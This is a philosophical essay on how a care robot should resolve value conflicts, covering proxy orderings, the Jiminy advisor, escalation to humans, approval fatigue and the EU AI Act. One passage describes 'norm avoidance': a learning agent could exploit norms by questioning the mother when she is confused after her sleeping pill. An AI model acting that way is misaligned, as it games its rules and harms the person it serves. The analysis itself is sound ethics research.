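Relabelling is the most damaging of the four tests. Unless one side has no argument at all, a designer can reverse any count of this kind by splitting the values on the losing side until they outnumber the rest. The only limit on this is good sense about what counts as a separate value. A designer who wants to use the rule should run the count under every set of labels that a reasonable person might defend, and act on the result only if it is the same every time, which it isn't in the robot's case.

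Switching the nightly log on or off doesn't affect the count, so the rule passes the default test as long as one option wins. But when two values support each option, a tie is certain. Gustafsson and Torpman's rule for ties between theories is, roughly, to avoid following a theory that you have violated more recently than the theories tied with it. Under that rule, a robot evenly divided between safety and respect that had told the daughter once would have to go on telling her. If the log was on when the robot arrived, the factory setting would determine what the robot does after every later fall.

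Counting orderings gives the same result whoever the robot serves, because it doesn't use anyone's views. It passes the change-of-person test much as a rule that always put safety first would. Counting people's views instead brings back the question of whose views to count, since a survey of residents and a survey of their daughters might have opposite majorities. That is still an improvement, because the maker can publish a list of who answered and the families can object to it.

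Publishing the count alone would be misleading, because a family that reads only "silence is accepted under four of the six orderings" may well believe that somebody asked six people. The maker would also have to publish the value labels, the arguments attached to them and the results under other labels.

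## Adopting the value ordering of the person the agent serves

Sarah, who could afford a car or a holiday but not both, could choose by her own value ordering without considering anyone else's. The robot has no ordering of its own, but its designer could have it adopt the ordering of the person it serves. Suppose the mother ranks privacy first, then autonomy, then safety, and the daughter ranks safety first, then privacy, then autonomy. Adopting either ordering resolves the impasse. A robot that adopts the mother's ordering does not tell the daughter about the fall, and a robot that adopts the daughter's ordering does.

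### Acting as a proxy

People expect this of anyone who acts for them. Someone who bids at an auction for a friend should go by what the painting is worth to the friend. The argument that an artificial agent should do the same has three premises:

1. The agent acts as a proxy for the person it serves.
2. A proxy should decide as the person it represents would decide.
3. What that person would decide depends on how she ranks the values at stake.

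So the agent should use her value ordering.

Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, give a reason for thinking of agents as proxies. An agent's own life has little value, since anyone can copy or replace it. It feels no pleasure or pain and has no experience of liberty or fraternity. Human values therefore make little sense as the agent's own, so they treat agents as proxies for people in simulations and transactions, and give each agent the values of the person it represents. (They leave the question of what values might suit software itself for another paper.)

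Adopting the value ordering of the person the agent serves seems right for a transaction. If Katie sends an agent to book her trip to Paris, her preference for comfort over speed should settle the matter. Trevor's agent can book him a plane, and neither agent has made a mistake. But an agent's lack of values doesn't by itself show that it should take up one person's. A good judge sets her own values aside without adopting the plaintiff's. The booking agent can serve Katie alone because nobody else has much at stake in how she travels, whereas the robot's decision affects two women who disagree.

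### Two people to represent

The first premise assumes that the agent serves one person. The daughter pays for the robot, but the mother lives with it, and she is the one who fell and asked for secrecy. Naming either of them as the principal, the person on whose behalf the robot acts, decides the case before anyone has compared safety with privacy.

Payment is a weak reason to choose the daughter as the person the agent serves. When parents pay for their adult son's lawyer, the lawyer still takes instructions from the son and keeps his secrets from his parents. The case for the mother is better, because the news concerns her health and is hers to share. But this is K1, the argument from privacy. A designer who chooses her for this reason has already accepted that argument without weighing the daughter's view, which may be that her mother's falls are the family's business.

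The designer could rely on consent instead. If both women agreed when the robot arrived that it would work for the mother, neither can complain that the designer picked a side. Consent is probably the best basis for choosing whom the robot serves, although it doesn't help when nobody discussed the question or when the daughter set everything up herself.

The robot could also serve the daughter on the bill and the mother on her own health. Most families would find that natural. The dispute would then be about which matters belong to whom. If another fall would force the daughter to give up her job to look after her mother, it is hard to say that the first fall concerned only the mother.

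A designer can also mistake whom the agent serves by not considering the question. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, describes a chess program that can take a draw or play on from a position it will lose unless its opponent makes a mistake. It takes the draw, which would be right for an individual player, but it is playing for a team that needs a win, a situation its designer never considered. A robot built for people who live alone might fail in the same way when it serves a family.

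### Deciding as she would decide

The second premise is that a proxy should decide as the person would, but a proxy could instead do what is best for the person. Relatives of an unconscious patient can take either approach. A robot that did what was best for the mother would have to weigh her safety against her privacy itself, so it would have no reason to adopt her ordering. The argument therefore works only if the robot defers to what she would choose, even when she would choose badly.

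The agent has a good case for deferring to the mother when the risk is her own. Bench-Capon recalls that Achilles preferred a short, glorious life to a long, obscure one, and nobody thought the worse of him. Bench-Capon thinks an agent may accept risks to itself but not endanger others. By that standard, the mother can put her privacy above her safety, since she is the one who would fall.

Still, a proxy can't do everything the person could. If the mother falsely told her daughter that she'd had a lovely quiet week, many people would forgive her, yet object to a machine that told the same lie on her behalf. It is easier to defend a machine that keeps quiet for her.

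The third premise treats a person as having one ordering, but people rank values differently in different roles. *The Jiminy Advisor* gives the example of self-driving cars: as pedestrians, people prefer cars that would sacrifice one passenger to save several people on foot, but they would rather not buy such a car. Likewise, the mother might want her own falls kept secret but be furious if her sister's robot kept her sister's falls secret.

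The robot may also know only part of the mother's ordering. Knowing how she ranks privacy against autonomy doesn't settle what to do about the fall. What the robot needs to know is where safety stands, and it could learn this from what she has done before. Bench-Capon and Modgil list methods for recovering orderings from decided court cases. One builds a theory that explains the cases and keeps improving it until no better theory turns up. Another starts from the conclusions that a court accepted and finds every ordering that would accept them. Applied to the mother, such a method would show that safety is not her first value if she has twice asked the robot to keep a fall quiet. Four orderings would remain, which is enough for another fall of the same kind but perhaps not for a different problem. (Asking her is simpler, but it has difficulties of its own.)

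### Orderings that a proxy should refuse

Some people rank values in ways that neither they nor an agent serving them should act on. Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss the ant who refuses to feed the grasshopper in winter, and they borrow from earlier work the limit that a person should not rank her own lesser values above the more important values of others. An ant who puts her own pleasure above the grasshopper's life breaks this limit, so an agent that represents her should feed the grasshopper.

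The limit leaves room for disagreement. Suppose the ant has promised to feed the grasshopper in return for her singing, but the harvest fails and there is not enough food for both. The ant must choose between justice and her own life, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think she can justify either choice. They would not admit any ordering that makes it acceptable for her to refuse the grasshopper food when there is plenty.

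Bench-Capon later made the limit more precise with Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The most basic needs are physical ones such as food. Above them come safety, then love and belonging, then esteem, and finally self-fulfilment. Bench-Capon distinguishes three ways of ranking one's own needs against somebody else's:

- It is selfish to put one's own higher need above another person's more basic need.
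- It is altruistic to put another person's more basic need above one's own higher need.
- It is sacrificial to put another person's higher need above one's own more basic need.

An ethical agent is never selfish. It may sacrifice its own needs for someone else's, but it doesn't have to. When its need and the other's are on the same level, it is normal for it to prefer its own.

This works well for the ant, but it gives a strange result for the mother. Maslow's safety level includes freedom from fear, and his esteem level includes independence and the respect of others. The daughter is frightened for her mother. If the mother keeps her falls secret in order to stay independent, she puts her own need for esteem above her daughter's need for safety, which makes her selfish, and an ethical proxy would overrule her. That can't be right in general, because it would let any sufficiently anxious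 relative into anyone's private affairs. The mother could reply that secrecy protects her from a move to a care home, which she dreads. Her need is then also for safety, and she is allowed to put it before her daughter's. Bench-Capon uses Maslow for the idea of a hierarchy and doesn't defend the details of the list, but the result for the mother depends on those details.

A different worry arises when the person ranks someone else's interests above her own. Suppose the mother breaks her hip and tells the robot not to ring for help because her daughter has an exam in the morning. A person may make a sacrifice like that for her child, but it is much less clear that a machine should make it on her behalf. It would be horrifying if the robot didn't ring for help only because it had inferred from her past behaviour that she would want this.

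### One ordering for every agent

The limit rules out some orderings but doesn't determine which of the rest the agent should use. Bench-Capon and Modgil look for orderings that a society accepts in its court decisions, which often show which value the judges put first, and in its stories, which often teach a ranking of values. These sources can support different orderings. The fable of the ant and the grasshopper presents refusing food to the idle as right, whereas in the parable of the prodigal son, which fits the same formal model, the father feeds the son who wasted his inheritance.

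Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that several value orderings may explain a society's decisions equally well. They object that giving every agent the same ordering would impose the designer's view, and this objection still applies if the designer chose from among these orderings. Agents with different orderings could also take on different social roles.

The proxy rule produces diversity without anyone planning it, since 100,000 robots in 100,000 homes would adopt 100,000 orderings. This is its main advantage over a rule that the maker writes once for everybody. But Bench-Capon and Modgil want the agent to follow both the values of the person it represents and an ordering that society accepts, and these can conflict. The natural way to reconcile them is to let society set the outer limits and let the person choose within them. Somebody still has to decide where the limits lie, and Bench-Capon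 says that the designer, not the agent, supplies the virtues and their priorities.

### Persuasion and deliberation

Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish two kinds of dialogue between people who rank values differently. In persuasion, the listener's ordering takes precedence. In deliberation, the parties have to decide together what to do, and neither can dictate the ordering, so they talk partly to find one that everyone concerned can accept.

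A robot on the phone with the daughter could easily confuse these. If it explains its policy of keeping confidences, it is trying to persuade her, so it should look for a reason that works under her ordering. K3 is a good candidate because the daughter cares most about safety, and a mother who knows that the robot reports on her may hide dangerous falls. But the daughter's ordering determines only which explanation the robot gives. If the robot also acted on the listener's ordering, it would side with whichever woman was speaking to it, as in the earlier cases of a user who supplies a convenient ordering.

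The mother and the daughter should decide together how the robot responds to falls, and adopting one woman's ordering cuts their deliberation short. This objection doesn't apply when one person has the authority to decide alone. Sarah, for example, doesn't have to deliberate with Jeremy about her own car. Where both people have a claim, deliberation might produce a ranking that neither began with, such as safety first after an injury and privacy first otherwise. The robot could then act as a proxy for both of them.

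### The Jiminy's three steps

Often the parties are not there to deliberate. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a component that does some of the deliberating for them. They think no single party should define moral behaviour for a machine, because the result will favour that party and neglect everyone else. Instead, every stakeholder supplies norms in advance. Some norms are instructions, and others are definitions, such as a rule that registering a company in Norway counts as doing business there.

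In their main example, a smart speaker overhears evidence of a serious threat to society. The stakeholders are the law, the household and the manufacturer. The household's own norms conflict, because it wants its privacy protected and also wants grave threats reported, but taken alone it comes down on the side of privacy. When the stakeholders disagree, the Jiminy takes up to three steps, and stops if one of them removes the conflict:

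| Step | What the speaker should do |
|---|---|
| (Each stakeholder alone) | Law: obey the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission. |
| 1. Put all the arguments together | Either collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| 2. Combine the norms themselves | Either obey the law, including data protection law, and report; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and obey data protection law |
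| 3. Rank the stakeholders for this context | Obey the law, including data protection law, and report the threat |

The first step sometimes ends a dispute because one party's argument defeats another's, but here it leaves two positions. The second step combines norms from different stakeholders into new arguments. Together, the manufacturer's definition of doing business in Norway and the law's rule about businesses in Norway imply that the speaker must follow data protection law. This makes matters worse by adding a third position. But in a variant where the law permits businesses not to protect privacy, the combined norms leave only one position.

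In the third step, the Jiminy applies its own rules about who takes precedence. The law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects data. The law outranks the household if there is a serious threat, and otherwise the household outranks the law. When there is such a threat, the law's argument defeats the household's argument for privacy, so the household's other argument, for reporting, is no longer defeated.

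In the robot's case, combining the arguments does not resolve the original impasse between T and the pair K1 and K2. Combining norms can also misrepresent the people who hold them. Suppose the mother's norm is that her health is private except from those who care for her, and the daughter's is that whoever pays for the robot counts as caring for her mother. Together these norms support telling the daughter about her mother's health. The mother never made that argument and would reject it, because by "those who care for her" she meant her doctor. Liao and colleagues suggest that for sensitive uses the stakeholders might prefer to stop at the earliest step that resolves the conflict, partly to avoid mixing one party's norms with a rival's.

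The agent must still rank the mother and daughter. A plausible rule ranks the mother first if she is unhurt and the daughter first if the mother is injured. Liao and colleagues add a safeguard that stops stakeholders from triggering a ranking in their own favour merely on their own opinion, so the daughter could not put herself first just by insisting, against her mother's word, that a bruise is an injury. The main difficulty is that they take the ranking rules as given. Whoever writes that the mother comes first when she is unhurt has decided that her wishes matter more than the risk of a worse fall. Ranking people by context is more flexible than always following one principal, but someone still has to make a value choice when writing the rules.

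The Jiminy may also find no single answer. It can then let the agent choose freely, or give it a largest possible set of positions that don't conflict with each other. Liao and colleagues call the second option more biased but constructive.

An earlier version of their approach, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The parents' norms are that the house should tell them and not the police. The paper assumes its own ranking of six values, not that of the family who bought the house. Legality comes first and autonomy fourth, and under one of the paper's two ways of comparing sets of values, the house should call the police. The 2023 paper drops the fixed ranking because people may not agree on one.

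### Whose instructions a language model follows

Companies that build general-purpose models have to decide whom a model serves (its principals) for millions of users at once. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, put OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the users as principals, and gives them decreasing trust, roughly in that order.

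Both companies rank people rather than values here. Neither asks the model to adopt the user's value ordering on contested moral questions. By default, the model should present the main views fairly and not take a side, unless the company considers the matter settled. This suits a student who wants to understand the debate about privacy, but a care robot can't use it to decide whether to mention a fall.

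The companies' rankings of people help only a little more. They would put the robot's maker before both women. When the daughter is on the phone, she is the user, and her mother is a third party unless the maker has said otherwise. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caring about the interests of people who are not its principals, and to respect a user's right to decide matters within her own life. That right would favour the mother if she counts as a user and her falls are a matter within her own life, but the daughter disputes at least the second condition.

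### Whether agents keep to a ranking

Choosing an ordering is no use if the agent doesn't follow it. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested the values of 14 language models working as agents, with tools to use and tasks to carry out. They built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks, each of which sets two values against each other without mentioning the conflict. Each task came with two model solutions, one leaning towards each value, which psychologists had checked. A language model then scored what the agent did for both values. From these scores, the researchers estimated a strength θ for each value, so that

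Pr(the agent favours v over u) = θ(v) / (θ(v) + θ(u))

and ranked the values by strength.

The 14 models, from ten model families, had much the same priorities. On an inventory of everyday values, family loyalty came in the top two for 10 of them, and privacy came in the bottom two for all 14. So a robot that ran on one of these models, without a prescribed ordering, might well lean towards the daughter. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because privacy in the inventory seems to mean something closer to having time alone than to keeping secrets. The similarity matters more for Bench-Capon and Modgil's hope of diversity, since a family would not get a different ranking just by buying from a different maker.

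A maker can't rely on a questionnaire to find out what its robot will do, either. Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and the models' priorities differed strikingly between the two. Priorities also shifted with the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. They shifted more when the researchers steered the agents through embedded "skills", packaged instructions that an agent can load.

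This is encouraging for a designer who wants the robot to follow the mother's ordering, but an agent may not keep to its new priorities consistently. Suppose steering gives privacy a strength of 3 and safety a strength of 1. The agent now ranks privacy higher but still favours safety in a quarter of the conflicts between them. If the same rate held for falls, the robot would have only about a 6% chance of keeping ten of them secret. A robot that followed the mother's ordering, as value-based argumentation defines it, would keep all ten secret.

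An agent can also obey an ordering in a way that defeats its purpose. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) builds on the Jiminy by having advisors that use argumentation supervise an agent that learns by trial and error. He describes a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which the agent exploits the norms, for example by reaching a situation where a norm no longer applies. Suppose the robot earns a reward for answering the daughter's questions and must keep the mother's secrets unless the mother is too confused to decide. It could learn to raise the subject just after the mother has taken her sleeping pill, when she may be confused.

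### The four tests

An agent that adopts the value ordering of the person it serves fails the change-of-person test by design, so the case for this approach depends on justifying the choice of person. Prior consent is a good justification because it doesn't depend on how anyone ranks privacy against safety. A maker who instead argues that the mother's health is her own business should say that this puts privacy above safety.

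The robot's nightly log does not change what the mother's ordering recommends. The important default is whom the robot treats as its principal before anyone has chosen. Many devices treat the person who sets up the account as the user, and here that is likely to be the daughter, so account setup could determine what happens after every fall.

Relabelling causes fewer problems here than it did for the count of orderings, because the mother can rank the new labels herself. If the designer splits safety into survival and health, she might rank survival above privacy and health below it. The robot would then tell her daughter about a fall that suggested the mother's life was in danger. The verdict changes because she has said more about what she cares about. Relabelling is a bigger problem for the limit on selfish orderings, because the mother's secrecy counts as selfish if the designer classifies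 it as esteem but acceptable if the designer classifies it as safety.

According to Bench-Capon, one strength of agents that choose by value preferences is that they can explain themselves in terms people commonly use to judge excuses. But the mother's ordering is private too, so the robot can't explain it to the daughter in advance. The maker can instead publish whose ordering the robot follows, for example by stating in the rental agreement that it follows the resident's wishes about news of her health.

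## Referring the decision to a human

The robot could ask a human instead of working out how the mother or her daughter ranks the values. This is called escalation, and it means handing over the decision or a question the decision depends on. It seems the natural response to an impasse, since the robot has no ranking of its own to apply. The robot can ask for four different things, and the answers serve different purposes.

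| The robot asks for | Example | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| a fact | "Has the doctor dealt with the risk of another fall?" | A yes defeats T under every ordering |
| a value ranking | "After a fall without injury, does safety come before privacy?" | It removes some of the six orderings |
| permission | "May I tell your daughter?" | A yes from the mother defeats K1 and K2 under every ordering |
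| a decision | "Should I tell her?" | The robot does what the person says |

If the mother gives permission, K1 and K2 both lose their basis, and telling the daughter is accepted under all six orderings. If she refuses, the impasse remains. Permission from the robot's maker would not resolve it, because neither K1 nor K2 is about the maker.

### What an answer adds

A fact or the mother's consent can end an impasse for everybody, but a ranking or a decision can't. If a nurse tells the robot to put safety first, the other orderings are still as reasonable as they were before. She may know more than the robot about second falls, but then she should tell it what she knows so that it can recalculate under every ordering. She has no way to measure how much a confidence matters compared with a broken hip. Her opinion on that would be evidence about the correct ordering only if there is one and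 she is good at recognising it.

The nurse adds a value ordering and is answerable for using it. The daughter can ask her for reasons, complain to her employer and hear an apology, none of which a robot can offer in the same sense. Many people would value this accountability even if the nurse's judgement were no better than a coin toss.

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome it when a machine's decision leaves nobody responsible. Handing over a choice can spare a person the heavy burden of making it. That is plausible for a nurse who would otherwise lie awake over a choice with no right answer, but less comforting to a daughter who wants to know why nobody told her.

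### Chang on hard choices

Ruth Chang has the best-developed case for involving a human, which starts from a claim about choice in general. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) asks why some choices stay hard even when we have all the information. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the two had been equally good, the improvement would have put the pie ahead. So neither was better, and they were not equally good. Chang says they are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for things to compare.

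The robot could use this as a test when the mother can't decide whether her daughter should know. It could ask whether she would agree if the daughter promised not to mention care homes. If the promise makes telling more attractive and she still can't decide, the two options were not equal for her.

Chang thinks a person can settle such a choice by committing to an option. Facts about the options give us most of our reasons, but when those reasons are on a par, we can create a further reason by committing to some feature of one option. If someone choosing between philosophy and law commits to intellectual excitement, she then has most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else might commit to financial security instead. A person can also drift, for example by taking the career that will please their parents. Chang regards drifting as rational, but not tossing a coin, which she thinks is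 never justified merely by how such options compare. It is hard to see why one is acceptable and the other isn't, since neither involves commitment.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang applies this to machines. She argues that because machines will increasingly make choices for us, they should recognise hard choices. She has since told Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), that this would be expensive but is necessary for alignment. In her view, forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts our values. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reports her view that machines cannot make commitments, so a machine that recognises a hard choice should stop and ask a human.

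Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes several objections:

- Chang doesn't say which machines she means. A language model can already say that a choice is hard and explain why. The planning software in a self-driving car adds up weighted costs for safety, comfort and progress, and always gets an answer.
- People have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices, and few of them have complained.
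- A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous.
- Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, and machines don't respond to reasons.

The third objection is the most serious, and it limits where the proposal can work. The second is weaker because, as Wang acknowledges, people supervise older software more closely and use it for narrower tasks. The last does not seem to count against the proposal, since a machine can flag a choice for a person without responding to the reasons itself.

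The robot's case is different because the impasse is between two people with firm views. The mother wants silence, and the daughter, if she knew, would want to be told. Chang's examples mostly concern people choosing for themselves, and she describes commitment as something a person does alone, without needing anyone else to recognise it. If a nurse commits to safety, that may give the nurse a reason to favour telling, but it doesn't explain why the mother should accept that reason. So Chang's account supports asking the mother about her own life much better than it supports asking a third person to settle a dispute.

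### When the human is torn too

People often hesitate over this kind of question. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, reanalysed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They looked for signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in 8 they found signs in two or more of the three choices. One participant, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependant and twenty for a patient without, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People can hesitate aloud and still have a preference, so these counts probably overstate how many were truly torn.

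Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when a system requires an answer. Each simulated person gave fixed weights to five features of the candidates for some benefit. A learning program tried to recover the weights by asking which of two candidates should get the benefit. When the simulated people were torn, they answered according to one of three habits. The table gives the value lost by following what the program had learned, as a share of the most that was at stake, averaged over 40 sets of weights.

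| How a torn person answers | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by her most important consideration alone | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, but the worst-case losses are large, especially in the last row. A nurse might side with the mother only because she hides her own falls from her children.

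In a further simulation, the people could say they were torn. With a moderate amount of indecision and 100 questions, the error in the learned weights was 0.014, on a scale that runs to 2. It was 0.16 when people always gave a definite answer, even though the program's assumptions about those answers were correct, and 0.34 when people could decline to choose and the program ignored those replies. People are torn when the considerations are nearly balanced, so their reports of indecision provide a lot of information about the weights. These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si point out that real people might say they are torn to avoid the effort of thinking.

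The robot should accept "I can't decide" as an answer, but it still won't know what to say to the daughter. It could ask a second person, who may be torn as well. It could invite the first person to choose anyway, in which case it should record that she had no clear preference, so that her choice isn't later treated as a considered ranking of privacy and safety. Or it could use a fallback, such as a lottery, that the mother and daughter agreed to beforehand.

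### The duty nurse

Asking somebody is itself an action, and it can promote or damage the values in dispute. Suppose that the mother lives in sheltered housing with a duty nurse on call. This adds a fourth argument:

- N: ask the nurse what to do, because a qualified person should answer for the decision (accountability).

K1 and K2 conflict with N because asking the nurse discloses the fall, and the mother asked the robot to tell no one. T conflicts with N because the daughter is on the phone, and consulting the nurse delays the warning. The conflicts run both ways. With four values there are 24 orderings:

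| Value ranked first | Accepted | Number of orderings | The robot should |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | T | 6 | tell the daughter |
| privacy or autonomy | K1, K2 | 12 | keep quiet |
| accountability | N | 6 | ask the nurse |

Asking the nurse is accepted under only 6 of the 24 orderings. That count depends on how the designer labelled the values, so it is not a reason to reject asking. But it does show that asking is a third contested option rather than a neutral one. A robot that always asks ranks accountability above privacy, autonomy and safety.

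Most of the opposition to consulting the nurse comes from disclosing the fall to her. If she had already seen it on her rounds, K1 and K2 would not count against consulting her. N would then conflict only with T and would be accepted under 18 orderings.

Asking the mother again discloses nothing, so K1 and K2 don't conflict with that either. If asking keeps the daughter waiting, T conflicts with it, and it is accepted under the 18 orderings that don't put safety first. If the robot asks soon after the fall, before the daughter rings, there is no delay and asking is accepted under all 24 orderings. The mother may also be more willing to agree once the shock has passed. But the robot should not keep asking, because K2 counts against wearing down a competent woman who has already said no.

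If the robot checked with the mother only after a fall, the check would reveal the fall to the daughter, just as an occasional refusal would. The robot should therefore check before every report.

### Putting the question

Based on the calculation, the agent should probably first ask the person whose consent would remove an objection, here the mother. If she can't answer, it should ask someone both women have accepted in advance. That person can't be the daughter, because the question would reveal the answer to her. The maker's helpline is also a poor choice, since its staff may prefer whatever leads to fewer complaints.

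The robot can reduce what it reveals. In a building with 40 flats, it could tell the nurse that a resident has had a harmless fall and wants it kept private, and that her family is asking. The nurse would then know only that one of 40 people had fallen. But without knowing which one, she couldn't notice that the resident had started a new medicine, which might change her advice. The designer has to decide how much good advice to give up for privacy, and that choice depends partly on the same values the robot is asking about.

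The wording is harder to get right. *MOREBENCH* found that language models were partial to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and to Kant's ethics of duty, so a model that summarises the dispute freely may present one side more persuasively. A fixed form is safer. It could state each option with only the best argument for it, since listing every argument would favour silence, which has two arguments while telling has one. The options could be given the same length and put in random order, and the form could withhold any recommendation until the nurse has replied.

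The robot also needs a limit on how long it waits for an answer, and the harm from waiting depends on the facts, as with any other delay. The fallback it uses when the limit expires matters more. If the nurse misses three calls in ten and the robot then keeps quiet, the maker's choice of fallback determines the outcome in 30% of the cases, and the log should record this. A designer should choose the fallback as carefully as if there were no nurse.

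Finally, the designer must decide whether an answer applies to the next fall. A person can withdraw a commitment, in Chang's sense, a moment after making it. But the two women have an interest in knowing what the robot will do, so an answer should probably stand for similar falls until the person who gave it, or someone else with authority, changes it.

Flanigan and Si show that answers about single cases can also mislead when people care about the overall pattern. Suppose the mother would like about half of her falls kept private, with a slight lean towards silence. If the robot asks about two falls separately, and she doesn't know what it will do about the other, she will lean towards silence both times. A robot that learns from these replies will conclude that she never wants her daughter to know. She would dislike that rule almost as much as one that reported everything. It is better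 to ask her what the robot should do about falls in general.

### How often to ask, and who takes the blame

A system that asks too often causes approval fatigue, in which people tend to approve requests without reading them because there are so many. Suppose again that a maker has 100,000 robots, and each sees one harmless fall a year and asks about it. That is about 274 questions a day. At ten minutes each, they take 46 hours of work, which six people can do in eight-hour shifts. If the robots also ask about unexpected visitors and skipped meals, so that each asks one question a day, the same six people would have 1.7 seconds for each question and would probably approve whatever the robot suggested.

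Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, even when one's own information contradicts them. Feedback can normally reduce it. If a machine misreads an X-ray, a later test may expose the mistake, and the doctor learns to look more closely. In an impasse, there is often no such test. Nobody can show the nurse that she was wrong to put privacy first, so a habit of agreeing with the robot might never be corrected.

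A maker could measure how much the robot's recommendation influences nurses by hiding it in a random tenth of cases. If nurses chose to tell 60% of the time without a recommendation and 20% of the time when the robot recommended silence, the recommendation would be changing about 40 decisions in every hundred. The maker would then know that the nurses were not judging independently.

To ask less often, the agent must recognise the cases that matter, and current systems may not do this well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused the same veterinary questions under some reasoning settings but not others. A model's uncertainty is not a good guide either. Wang points out that a model may spread its probability evenly between two options because it lacks information, because they are equally good, or because they are hard to compare. Only the last case calls for a person's values.

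Wang suggests, but does not test, giving an agent several sets of weights, each a permissible way of trading off its objectives. The agent acts if all the sets favour the same option and treats the choice as hard if they conflict. Checking every value ordering works similarly, and takes little computation for a robot with few values. But the check flags trivial conflicts as readily as grave ones, so the designer has to add a threshold, and in setting it ranks the matters on which people get a say. Stakes may not be the right basis for that threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the stakes.

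Poorly designed escalation also puts blame on the wrong person. If a nurse approves a recommendation in 1.7 seconds and the mother later breaks her hip, the record will show the nurse's name. But the nurse was not meaningfully responsible, because she had no time to think and perhaps no real power to refuse. The maker should be held responsible for the result, because it chose how many questions to send her and how many colleagues to give her.

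### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override that output and stop the system.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law has postponed them. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are products, or parts of products, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A care robot might come under the later date if it counts as such a product.

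Article 14 does not settle the robot's case even where it applies. It requires that a person be able to step in, but not that the robot ask. It doesn't say who that person should be when two people disagree, or which value that person should put first. A maker could satisfy much of it with a well-trained operator and a stop button, but the daughter would still not know about the fall.

### The four tests

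Relabelling the values affects whether the robot asks a human. Splitting "life" into two values removed the agreement about Hal's duty to replace the insulin, so it would also give an agent a reason to refer that duty to a human. The wording of the question matters too, since a nurse may answer differently if the question describes silence as concealment.

Escalation passes the default test only if somebody replies within the time limit, or if the fallback doesn't depend on an arbitrary setting such as whether the nightly log is on. A designer can check whether people reply in time by measuring how often the fallback takes effect.

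The answer will often depend on which person the robot asks, as it does when the robot permanently adopts one person's ordering. The designer needs to justify the choice of person unless the robot is asking for consent. The robot asks the mother for permission because K1 and K2 are about her, not because it treats her as a better judge of safety and privacy than the nurse.

Escalation can be transparent. The maker can publish whom the robot asks, what it reveals to them, how long it waits and what it does if nobody replies. The mother can then object to the robot consulting the nurse before she ever falls. The robot's record of a decision can also include who made it and why, and it should include whether the person asked had a clear preference, was torn or never replied.
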